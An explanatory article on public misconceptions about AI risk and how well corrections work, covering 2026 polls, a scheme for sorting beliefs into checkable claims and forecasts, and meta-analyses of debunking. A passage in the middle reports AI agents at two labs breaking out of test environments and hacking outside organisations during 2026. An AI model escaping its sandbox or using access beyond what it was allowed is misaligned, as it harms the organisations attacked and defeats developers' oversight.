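# Does correcting public misconceptions about AI risk work?

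## What the public believes about AI risk and what a correction is

Some of the public's beliefs about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are plainly false. Some of these false beliefs lead people to dismiss the risks, and others lead people to exaggerate them. The risks range from job losses and fraud to existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of human control over the future. Psychologists and political scientists have spent decades studying what happens when someone corrects a false belief, mostly about health, politics and climate. Few have tested corrections about AI, so most of the evidence on whether they work comes from other subjects.

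Suppose a bus driver hears on a podcast that an AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. He finds this reassuring, since nobody has shown that any machine is conscious. A week later, he reads a short article explaining that the claim is wrong. Harm depends on a system's capabilities and goals, and malicious software that wasn't conscious has already shut down hospital computers.

He may drop the belief and begin to worry. He may also drop it and worry no more than before, because the real reason for his calm was that he thinks engineers can always shut an AI down. He may worry more but still oppose new regulation, because he trusts the government even less than he trusts the companies. Or he may dismiss the correction and a month later remember only the podcast. A researcher who asked him only about consciousness would record the same success in the first three cases. A campaigner who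 wanted his support for a law would count only the first as a possible success.

### The basic terms

A misconception is a belief that available evidence shows to be false, such as the driver's belief about consciousness. The forecasts "AI will probably wipe us out this century" and "AI will almost certainly never do that" are not misconceptions, because informed people disagree about them. Informed people also disagree about value judgements, such as how much danger faster medical progress would justify.

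A correction, which researchers also call debunking, tells people that a claim they may already have heard is false and explains why. Inoculation, or prebunking, warns people about a false claim or a misleading technique, and refutes it, before they encounter it. If the driver had read his article the week before the podcast, the article would have been an inoculation, though its wording could have been nearly the same.

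A correction can also have a backfire effect, which means it leaves people more convinced of the false claim than they would have been without it. If the driver finishes the article and says he is now surer than ever, he may have been growing surer anyway, perhaps because he kept listening to the podcast. Only a comparison with similar people who never saw the correction can show whether the correction is responsible.

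That comparison between groups is also how researchers measure success, and they usually report it as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. Say that 200 people rate their agreement with "an AI must be conscious to be dangerous" from 0 to 100. Half of them have read a correction and average 50. The other half have not, and average 60. If the standard deviation is 25, then

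*d* = (60 − 50) / 25 = 0.4

Researchers usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large, so this correction's effect falls in between. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the correction now agrees with the claim less strongly than about 66% of those who didn't. Many readers will still believe the claim despite this shift. The value of *d* depends on the spread of the answers as well as the gap, so the same ten points would have given a *d* of 0.8 if the standard deviation had been 12.5.

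### Why a false claim can outlive its correction

In health and politics, corrections usually lower belief in the claim they target. But a person can accept a correction and still reason as if they had never heard it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, a 1994 paper by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, is the classic demonstration.

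Participants read a series of short messages about a warehouse fire. One message said that a storage closet near where the fire began held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Some participants later read a message saying that the closet had been empty. Others read a version that never mentioned paint or gas. Everyone then answered some questions that tested their memory of the messages and others that called for an inference, such as what might have caused the explosions.

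Most people who read the correction could report it when the researchers asked directly. Yet when they had to explain the explosions, many still mentioned the paint and the gas, and they did so far more often than people who had never heard of either. It made little difference whether the correction came straight after the false detail or several messages later. People relied on the paint and gas less when the messages also offered another explanation, arson. A plausible reading is that the correction alone left the explosions without a cause, so people used the only one they had.

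The driver could also accept the correction and still reason from the old idea. He might agree that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, but when a friend asks why he isn't worried, he answers that it's only a program and doesn't want anything.

It is uncertain how far findings about a fictional fire apply to AI. Participants had no reason to defend their belief in the gas cylinders, which they had held for a few minutes and which affected nothing in their lives. People may have held a belief about AI for years and tied it to their job, their politics or a favourite film, which probably makes it harder to change. The experiment does show that people can accept a correction without reasoning from it, so researchers have to ask about both.

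### What Americans said in 2026

Polls give the starting point for any correction, though they mostly measure feelings and priorities. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults a new open-ended question: "What technology comes to mind when you first think of AI?" *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots, either in general or by brand. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Most Americans therefore don't think first of killer robots, though they may have in the past.

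In late September, after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), Quinnipiac University pollsters asked Americans how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, for a headline figure of 73%. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

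The third poll, by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked people about the pace of AI development. 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Labow (2026), in her summary for the polling centre, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

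The answer options affect these numbers more than a headline suggests. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share worried about the pace, 63%. But Pew counted "not sure" as an answer, which 16% gave, and only 19% called the pace about right and 2% too slow. The AP-NORC answers add up to 99%, so almost no one was counted as undecided. Opinion may have shifted a little in the seven months between the surveys, but some of the people who seemed content with the pace in October may have had no view.

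Comparisons between YouGov (2026) polls also call for caution. In a poll on May 9–11, 71% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast. About three weeks later, YouGov asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of Independents said "too quickly", so the national figure must have been lower than 71%. The drop is more likely to come from a change in wording, or from chance differences in who answered, than from the public calming down over those three weeks.

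The order of people's worries also changes when they have to choose between them. Most Americans in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to pick the greater worry, 33% chose autonomous AI agents and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm. These results are compatible because many people worry about both and consider human misuse the greater worry.

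### Did concern about losing control halve?

Some people cite a figure that conflicts with this evidence, a fall in public concern about losing control of AI from 67% to 36% in two years. They attribute it to the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that tries to raise public awareness of AI. If the figure were right, concern would have fallen by nearly half during two years of loud warnings, and anyone planning to correct misconceptions would want to know why.

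There is little support for the claim that concern about loss of control halved. The report in question is Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. The foundation's July 2025 announcement of the report listed seven key findings, none of which was a fall in concern about control. A later paper, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), cites the report among polls in which concern about loss of control was "holding steady" at around 60%. Its first two authors work at Seismic. The paper argues that messages about extinction fail to mobilise the public, and a halving of concern would have strongly supported that argument. It does mention that some other polls suggest a decline in concern about AI harms.

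Trippenbach and colleagues describe a single round of fieldwork, in June 2025, with about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. A single round cannot show a fall in concern, so the 67% would have to come from an earlier survey with its own question and sample. Until someone compares the two questions, the claim that concern halved deserves little weight.

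Even if both percentages are genuine, they could differ over two years without anyone having changed their mind. The simplest way this could happen is if concern was defined differently in each survey. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned and 38% were very concerned. Anyone who compared the first measure from one survey with the second measure from the next would report that concern had roughly halved, even if public opinion had not changed.

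Survey results also depend on how the worry is worded. A few weeks after Seismic's fieldwork, the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 US adults, "How concerned are you about the following issues surrounding AI?" According to Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, 85% were concerned about "Loss of human oversight in AI use". The scale raised that figure, because it offered three grades of concern (somewhat, very and extremely) and only one answer for people with none. Only 58% were "very" or "extremely" concerned. "Loss of human oversight" could also mean a bank turning down a loan with no person checking, which is very different from machines taking over. The two surveys took place so close together that a change of mood can hardly explain the gap between Seismic's 36% and Verasight's 85%, so differences in the question, the scale and the countries would have to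 explain it.

Concern about AI varies widely by country. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew survey that asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. Americans were among the most worried, along with Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. Comparing an American poll from one year with a five-country average from two years later could therefore show a fall in concern even if opinion had not changed in any country.

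The date of a poll also matters. The best check on a trend is one question that the same pollster repeats to the same population, and in the American examples concern has risen. Knight (2026), in *Pew survey*, reports that 52% of US adults are now more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% when Pew first asked in 2021. In *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, a study for the research group Rethink Priorities, Jamie E and David_Moss (2025) also found that worry had risen since 2023, though most people still worried only a little or not at all. These results don't rule out a fall in concern in Europe, or on the narrower matter of control. The polls of autumn 2026 also can't settle what people thought in June 2025, because more than a year of news separates the two dates.

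*What does the public think about AI*, an overview by the AI governance research centre GovAI, warns that survey results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The Seismic figure has problems with all three.

### Concern is not understanding

None of these polls tested whether people's beliefs were true. Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of Americans say they have heard a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022, but about half of adults do not use chatbots. Having heard a lot about AI is also a poor indicator of knowing how it works. Surveys of how people think chatbots work come closer to measuring understanding.

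People can be very concerned about AI risk for good or bad reasons. One person may have followed the arguments about systems that pursue goals their makers never intended, while another may wrongly think scientists have proved that extinction is coming. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences picture a loss of control but distort their idea of what AI can do. That distortion could lead people to fear vengeful robots or to dismiss the whole subject as fiction. Low concern can also have good or bad reasons. The bus driver was calm because of an error, but somebody else may be calm after looking carefully at the evidence, and has no misconception to correct.

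Concern about AI is also a poor guide to voters' priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. About 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, yet only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. This gap could reflect indifference, as the title claims, but it could also reflect helplessness or a very loose reading of "likely", and a poll cannot show which. In any case, the belief that AI is likely to end humanity is a forecast, so a correction should not try to remove it.

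Some misconceptions make people worry too little about AI and others make them worry too much, so an accurate correction should sometimes raise worry and sometimes lower it. People who think a machine must be conscious to be dangerous should, if anything, worry more once they learn that this is false, while people who believe there is a proof that AI will cause extinction should worry less once they learn that no such proof exists. A campaign that perfectly corrected both misconceptions might leave average concern unchanged, and a pollster who measured only concern would conclude that it had failed.

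## Deciding which beliefs are misconceptions

Before correcting a belief about AI risk, someone has to establish that it is false. Published lists of AI myths are often wrong about this. Some writers call a forecast a myth because they disagree with it, and some lists that were accurate when they came out are wrong today. A reader who trusts such a list can end up with less accurate beliefs than before.

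### How to sort a belief

Sorting a belief takes five steps:

1. Write the claim down in the words of someone who believes it.
2. If it contains more than one claim, separate them.
3. Ask what kind of evidence could settle each one.
4. If no evidence available today could settle it, treat it as a matter for argument and leave it out of the correction.
5. Otherwise check the latest evidence, correct the claim only if it is false, and record the date.

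Claims can be classified by the kind of evidence needed to check them. Tests and technical documents can settle a claim about how AI systems work, such as "ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database". A claim about what an argument says, such as "people who worry about AI think robots will come to hate us", can be checked against what those people have written. Surveys can settle most claims about what other people think. The remaining claims are forecasts and value judgements, such as "AI will wipe us out this century" or "climate change deserves the money more".

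People can still discuss forecasts and value judgements, and some forecasts have much better support than others. But anyone arguing for a forecast or value judgement should give reasons and admit that informed people disagree. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, for example, the AI researcher Bengio answers objections to worrying about catastrophe while accepting that experts may disagree about how likely various outcomes are.

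Many everyday beliefs have to be split into separate claims before they can be classified. The bus driver thought that engineers can always shut an AI down. He may have meant that someone could cut the power to the computers that run today's chatbots, which is a largely true claim about how systems work. Or he may have been forecasting that people will be able to stop any AI that anyone ever builds.

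Claims of certainty need the same treatment. Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, rejects both the claim that we know superhuman AI will arrive this century and the claim that we know it won't. Whether it will arrive by then is a forecast, but readers can check whether anyone has shown that it must or that it can't.

### What people get wrong about chatbots

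The clearest misconceptions concern how the systems work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults and published the full dataset, which Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?* The survey found that 86% of respondents knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, but far fewer knew how they do it.

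When the pollsters asked what ChatGPT does with a question, 45% of people said it looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% chose the answer the pollsters counted as correct, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%, so using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it works.

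Mishra worries that people who imagine a database will trust chatbots too much, taking the answers for verified facts. Another result may matter more for beliefs about AI risk. A third of respondents thought AI learned to write because programmers wrote down rules for it. If that were true, a programmer could find a dangerous rule and delete it, and it would be reasonable to think careful programming could keep AI safe. In fact, developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves. They can't read those numbers like a list of rules to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

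The survey probably overstates how many people firmly hold these beliefs. The four answers about ChatGPT add up to 100%, so people who had no idea must have guessed. The database answer is also less wrong than it looks, because many chatbots now search the web before they reply. It would be false to tell people that chatbots never look anything up. It would be safer to say that a chatbot composes its answer, even after a search, and can get it wrong.

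### Why people rejected a warning in 2023

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* is useful evidence on how often people doubt AI risk because of a factual error, though it dates from 2023, when ChatGPT was still new. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

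To find out why people disagreed, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults online, asked whether they agreed, and had them explain their answers in their own words. The researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and one explanation could fall under several.

The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems mattered more, and many named climate change. Another 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said it was not a threat yet. Only 8.8% said AI would stay under human control, and the same share pointed to its benefits. Just 5%, about 17 people, said AI was not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough to do harm. Two people mentioned that it has no body.

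Factual errors are most likely among the answers about control, capability and bodies. At most 14.4% of those who disagreed, or about one in seven, gave any of these answers. The true share of errors could be lower, because some answers about control were forecasts that good regulation would keep AI safe. It could also be higher, because some people who said only that AI wouldn't cause extinction may have had a mistaken reason they didn't write down.

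Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from factual errors, at least as people explained it. Some well-informed critics also put other problems first. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) accepts that progress in AI may be making a rogue system more likely, but argues that other AI risks are as important and much more urgent. Explaining how chatbots work would not address that argument.

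People who said "not yet" are harder to classify. One of them wrote that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't even take dictation reliably. That was a fair complaint about 2023 technology, but it supports "not yet" only if there will be time to prepare later. Rethink Priorities noticed that many people left out that assumption. Someone could tell them what AI can do now, but whether there is time to wait is still a judgement.

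The percentages are rough because the sample did not represent the US population and people don't always know the real reasons for their opinions. The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which made it easy to reply that those are worse. A different statement might have drawn fewer complaints about priorities and more about the technology.

### Nine claims, sorted

The table sorts nine claims, some common among people who dismiss AI risk and some among people who fear it.

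| Claim | Class | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI must be conscious or hateful to be dangerous" | How systems work, or what an argument says | False |
| "Chatbots are only autocomplete" | How systems work | Roughly true of how they write, false as a limit on what they can do |
| "AI only does what its programmers told it to do" | How systems work | False in the sense most people mean |
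| "No AI has ever got out of its developers' control" | How systems work | False |
| "AI has already escaped human control for good" | How systems work | False |
| "Only people who know little about AI fear extinction" | What other people think | False |
| "Scientists have proved that AI will wipe us out" | What an argument says | False |
| "AI will wipe us out this century" | Forecast | Open to argument |
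| "Other problems matter more than extinction from AI" | Value judgement | Open to argument |

The claim about consciousness and hatred falls into two classes because people mean different things by it. Some, like the bus driver, think a machine without consciousness can't do serious harm. Others think researchers who warn about AI expect it to turn evil. According to the Future of Life Institute, those researchers mostly fear a very capable system with the wrong goals, which could harm people as a side effect, much as people building a dam might flood an anthill without hating ants.

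Here, a system has a "goal" if it steers towards a target, as a heat-seeking missile does. In *Debunking AI Myths* (2026), an essay from the Norwegian research centre Integreat, one researcher says that today's language models have no feelings, agency or intrinsic goals. Even if he is right, a system could still be dangerous in the way a missile is. Someone can accept that the argument about wrong goals doesn't depend on consciousness and still think the danger is remote.

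The claim "chatbots are only autocomplete" is difficult to correct because it is partly right. A language model does write one small piece of text at a time, and it first learns to do so by predicting the next piece of existing text. The Searchlight survey counted a similar description as the correct answer. TechRadar's *5 common myths about AI tools, debunked* and *AI myths busted*, a blog post by the web-hosting company Hostinger, even compare chatbots to autocomplete to correct other beliefs.

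The mistake in saying that chatbots only predict the next word is the word "only". Predicting the next word is sometimes very hard. If a detective story ends with "and the murderer is", a model that reliably predicts the name has to make good use of the clues. Developers also train models further by rewarding answers that people prefer or that solve a problem, so a finished chatbot does more than imitate the text it learned from. When developers connect it to other software, it can write commands that the software carries out. A good correction would agree that chatbots write by predicting, then explain why this doesn't restrict them to simple tasks.

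The claim that AI only does what its programmers told it to do is also true in one sense, since a computer does run the code that people give it. In an old Gizmodo list of AI myths, the researcher Loosemore called the claim a fallacy from the early history of computing, while Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that AIs are largely bound by their programming. But most people who find the claim reassuring seem to mean that AI will do only what its makers intended. That is false, because training can produce behaviour that nobody intended or wrote down.

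Events in summer 2026 disproved the claim that no AI has ever got out of its developers' control. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These incidents do not support the alarmist claim that AI has escaped human control for good, because the breaches happened during tests and the companies discovered and disclosed them.

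Claims about what other people think can be easy to check. The claim that only ignorant people fear extinction from AI is false, because Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, fears it. Checking a claim about how many experts share his fear would require a survey. Bengio and others who warn of catastrophe argue from risks and probabilities, and none of them has proof that extinction will happen.

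People who compile lists of myths often include forecasts. ITIF (2016), a US think tank on technology policy, listed five predictions as myths: that AI will destroy most jobs, make humans stupid, destroy privacy, enable bias and abuse, and eventually exterminate humanity. *Superintelligence is coming soon*, on the website AI Myths, calls the claim in its title a myth, gives reasons to doubt it, and concedes near the end that nobody can definitively refute speculation about superintelligent AI. The reasons may be good, but they are arguments about what will happen and don't show that the people being corrected were wrong.

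### How corrections go out of date

Forecasts can become checkable as time passes. ITIF dismissed the prediction that AI would enable bias and compared AI systems to shovels and tractors. About nine years later, *The Myths of AI*, by Mao and Acosta-Perez, treated bias as established. It cited facial recognition that makes more errors for some ethnic groups, and research on COMPAS, an algorithm US courts have used to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. According to that research, COMPAS gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants with similar profiles.

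Claims about what AI can't do go out of date especially fast. In a list of six myths, Google rejected the idea that AI is approaching human intelligence. Its evidence was that systems that generate melodies could not "currently" produce realistic speech, "much less paint a picture or play chess". A single chatbot can now hold a spoken conversation, make a picture and play chess. Google's claim may have been true when it was written, but the list is undated, so readers can't tell when that was.

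AI Myths has a similar problem. It describes AI systems as tools for single narrow tasks that are typically useless for anything else. That was a reasonable description of a chess program, but it does not fit a model that can write code, translate a letter and explain a tax form. By contrast, Moore, then the director of a biomedical informatics institute at Penn Medicine, wrote in April 2016 that many fears about AI were unfounded "at this point in time". Because he limited his claim to that time, readers today know to check whether it still holds.

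Some corrections are themselves doubtful. In late 2025, Mao and Acosta-Perez wrote that language models lack the novelty of true innovation. Months earlier, in May, Google DeepMind had announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on language models, had found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969, required. AI has produced much bigger mathematical results since then. Mao and Acosta-Perez could reply that this isn't "true" innovation, but nobody can check their claim unless they say what would count.

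The most serious cases involve loss of control. Hostinger surveyed 800 Americans and treated "AI is dangerous for humans" as a myth, so it counted the 56% who believed it as wrong. It told readers that humans control AI and that AI can be dangerous only when it gives inaccurate, biased or outdated information. TechRadar told readers that AI models can do only what they have been trained or told to do. Neither is a good description of an agent that leaves its test environment and breaks into another company's systems. Some of the people Hostinger corrected had a more accurate belief than the correction.

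Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (April 2026) argued that tales of AI developing a will to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about us than about language models. The break-outs that came to light a few months later show that AI agents can get into systems where they don't belong, but not that the agents had a will to survive. Anyone updating a correction should therefore change only the claims that the new evidence addresses.

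Lists from people who worry about AI go out of date too. The Future of Life Institute's list calls it a myth that people who worry about AI expect superhuman AI within a few years, and says most of them think it is at least decades away. It cites a 2015 conference poll in which the median researcher expected human-level AI by 2045. Many prominent people who worry about AI now expect superhuman systems within years, so the supposed myth is now true of them. An Australian list from February 2025, UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, will also need rechecking. It disputes reassuring beliefs that its writer considers "no longer true – if they ever were".

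Every correction needs a date and a fresh check before each use. News about the break-outs shows how exact the wording has to be. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 December, Stanciuc reported that the European Commission had so far only asked the companies for information, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A correction that said a formal investigation was under way would have been wrong on 6 December, though it might be right a few weeks later.

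It also helps to separate the parts of a correction that will stay true from those that could go out of date. For example, a writer might say: "AI agents at two companies broke out of tests in 2026 and hacked outside organisations. As of December 2026, no AI has permanently escaped human control." The first sentence will stay true, but writers need to check the second each time they use it.

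## How much a correction changes a false belief

An accurate correction usually lowers belief in a false claim but rarely removes it. Most estimates of how far belief falls come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. These averages range from 0.16 to 1.33 standard deviations, or about 4 to 33 points on a 100-point belief scale with a standard deviation of 25. The studies cover health, politics, science, conspiracy theories and invented news stories, so they can only suggest what a correction about AI would do.

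### Five averages

The highest figures come from *Debunking* (2017), in which Chan and colleagues combined 52 samples totalling 6,878 people. Corrections had an effect size of 1.14 to 1.33, well above the 0.8 that researchers call large. But the false claims had raised belief by an unusually large 2.41 to 3.08, so there was more to correct. People who read a correction still believed the claim much more than people who had never seen the claim, with a gap of 0.75 to 1.06.

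False claims probably have effects that big mainly when researchers make them up, as Johnson and Seifert did with the warehouse fire, because participants have no other knowledge to weigh against them. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy's *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 studies, supports this explanation. They measured effects as correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, and found an average of 0.35. For two groups of equal size, a correlation converts to an effect size like this:

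*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²) = 0.70 / 0.94 ≈ 0.75

The average correlation was 0.48 (a *d* of about 1.1) for claims researchers had invented, but only 0.14 (a *d* of about 0.28) for false claims already circulating.

The average effect of political fact-checks is about the same as that lower figure. Walter and colleagues' *Fact-Checking* (2020) combined 30 studies with 20,963 participants and found an average effect of 0.29. The effect was smaller when a fact-check used a "truth scale" (a rating such as "half true"), when it refuted only part of a claim, and when the claim came from an election campaign. It also shrank towards zero as the experiments more closely resembled how people see fact-checks in everyday life.

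The average effect is lowest for conspiracy theories. Lukasz Stasielowicz combined 273 results from 56 samples and 27,996 people in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*. Dolan (2026) reports the average effect as 0.16 in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*. A good correction may do better, because the average includes ridicule and general lessons in scepticism, which worked less well than checking specific claims. But the average may also be too high. Many of the studies were too small to detect modest effects reliably, which tends to inflate published results, and participants could often guess the purpose of the study and may have answered to please the researcher.

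The main source on correcting false beliefs about science is a 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín, who both worked on the 2017 paper. After they fixed errors in their data, it covered 75 studies and 245 effect sizes on subjects such as vaccines and climate change. The average correction effect was 0.39.

| Meta-analysis | Subject | Evidence | Average *d* | Points out of 100 (standard deviation 25) |
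|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2017 | Misinformation in general | 52 samples | 1.14 to 1.33 | 29 to 33 |
| Walter and Murphy, 2018 | Misinformation in general | 65 studies | about 0.75 | 19 |
| Chan and Albarracín, 2023 | Science | 75 studies | 0.39 | 10 |
| Walter and colleagues, 2020 | Politics | 30 studies | 0.29 | 7 |
| Stasielowicz | Conspiracy theories | 56 samples | 0.16 | 4 |

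### The dispute over science misinformation

The 2023 meta-analysis is probably best known for the average in its abstract, which was only 0.11 (0.19 before the authors fixed the errors). Because the average was so low, the abstract described attempts to debunk science misinformation as "on average, not successful". The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.04 to 0.26, so the true average could have been zero.

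The 0.11 is so much lower than the 0.39 because Chan and Albarracín pooled the correction effect with the persistence of misinformation, which they gave a minus sign. The correction effect is the difference in belief between people who saw only the false claim and people who also saw the correction. The persistence of misinformation is the difference that remains between corrected people and people who never saw the claim.

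In a hypothetical study, researchers ask three groups how strongly they believe a false claim about a vaccine. People who never saw the claim average 3.0, people who saw only the claim average 5.0, and people who saw the claim and then a correction average 4.2. The standard deviation is 2.

Correction effect = (5.0 − 4.2) / 2 = 0.40

Persistence = (4.2 − 3.0) / 2 = 0.60

Signed average = (0.40 − 0.60) / 2 = −0.10

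The false claim raised belief by 2.0 points and the correction lowered it by 0.8, undoing 40% of the increase. Yet the signed average is negative, which Chan and Albarracín define as a sign of backfire, even though the corrected group here believes the claim less than the uncorrected group does.

The next table keeps the same false claim and varies how well the correction works.

| Belief after correction | Damage undone | Correction effect | Persistence | Signed average |
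|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 4.2 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| 4.0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3.0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | +0.50 |

The signed average is zero when a correction removes exactly half of the error, however large the error was. An average of zero therefore does not mean that the correction had no effect.

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) made this objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, published in the same journal as the meta-analysis. They attributed the null result to pooling two distinct kinds of effect. They also reviewed 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing against science misinformation.

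Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied the same day in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. They wrote that they had aimed to find out which features make corrections work better, and that pooling gave them more data for this. Only 28% of the experiments measured both gaps, while 45% measured only the correction effect and 27% only the persistence. Their defence of pooling is reasonable for that purpose, because a feature that strengthens a correction should increase the correction effect and reduce the persistence, and both changes raise the signed average. But pooling doesn't help someone who wants to know how much corrections change beliefs.

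Chan and Albarracín also argued that pooling the correction and persistence results dealt with publication bias, which arises when researchers leave disappointing results unpublished. They checked for it with funnel plots, which chart each result against its precision and should be roughly symmetrical if nothing is missing. Weak effects seemed to be missing from the correction results, and cases where little of the false belief survived seemed to be missing from the persistence results. The plot looked more balanced when they pooled the two sets, but pooling can hide the asymmetry in each set without removing it. If they are right about the missing results, 0.39 is probably too high.

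The two teams disagree about whether anyone was misled. Chan and Albarracín rechecked the 52 papers and found only six that called corrections of science misinformation ineffective. They say that "debunking effect" was their technical term for the pooled figure, and that they never claimed corrections had no effect. But most people use "debunk" and "correct" interchangeably, so the confusion was predictable. Albarracín is an author of one of the six papers, which says the effect of corrections in the 2023 meta-analysis was not statistically significant. That is true of the pooled figure, but the effect of corrections was significant, with a confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50.

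The null result may also depend on the statistical method. Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reproduced the null result from the original data and code, but found a significant effect when they used other methods of meta-analysis.

Butler and colleagues worked from Chan and Albarracín's own data, so the two teams disagree mostly about how to summarise it. They have since agreed on some points. Two weeks after the exchange, Albarracín and Briony Swire-Thompson, one of Butler's co-authors, were both co-authors of a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*. In it, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) conclude that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them.

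### How far to trust an average

Joe Simmons, co-author of the statistics blog Data Colada, had already criticised pooling correction and persistence effects in *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, June 2025). He compared it to averaging the five pounds a dieter lost with the five they still hoped to lose, and concluding that the diet had done nothing. When he separated the two kinds of effect, he got 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence.

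In their response to the blog post, Chan and Albarracín gave the two effects as 0.39 and −0.34, using a slightly different statistical model. They also said they had combined the effects with established multivariate methods rather than averaging them. This makes little practical difference, since Simmons found that a simple average of all the effects was also 0.11.

These figures give only a very rough estimate of how much of the damage a typical correction undoes. Dividing 0.39 by the sum of the two gaps, 0.73, gives 53%, but the two gaps come largely from different experiments. Within a single experiment, the correction effect and the persistence add up to the effect of the false claim, but the averages in the 2017 meta-analysis do not. There, the correction effect and the persistence add up to 2.39 at most, which is less than even the lowest estimate for the effect of the false claims,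 2.41.

Simmons told his readers not to cite his separate figures either. He objects to averaging studies that have little in common, and to averaging bad studies with good ones. Walter and Murphy's results illustrate the first problem. Their overall correlation of 0.35 doesn't describe the effect for either invented claims (0.48) or real ones (0.14). If psychologists had run more experiments like the warehouse fire, the average would have been higher without any correction being more effective.

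The average effect of 0.39 is not a reliable prediction of how far a charity's article about AI would shift beliefs. We can be much more confident that corrections reduce false beliefs, because that conclusion doesn't depend on the average. Most of the individual correction effects in the science data are positive, and van der Linden and colleagues cite research in which fact-checks worked in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. We can also be fairly confident that corrections tend to leave some of the false belief in place, since researchers have found this in experiments as different as the warehouse fire and tests on vaccine myths.

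For beliefs about how AI works, research on refutation texts may be a better guide than any of the five averages. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. *The effectiveness of refutation text*, a meta-analysis by Danielson and colleagues, compared such texts with ordinary ones on scientific subjects and found that the refutation texts consistently did better. It covered 76 studies and 294 effect sizes, and 18 of its 71 articles were unpublished, which makes publication bias less of a worry. The belief that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database resembles many scientific misconceptions, such as the idea that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. Both are plausible guesses about a mechanism, and few people have a political reason to defend them.

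### What makes a correction stronger or weaker

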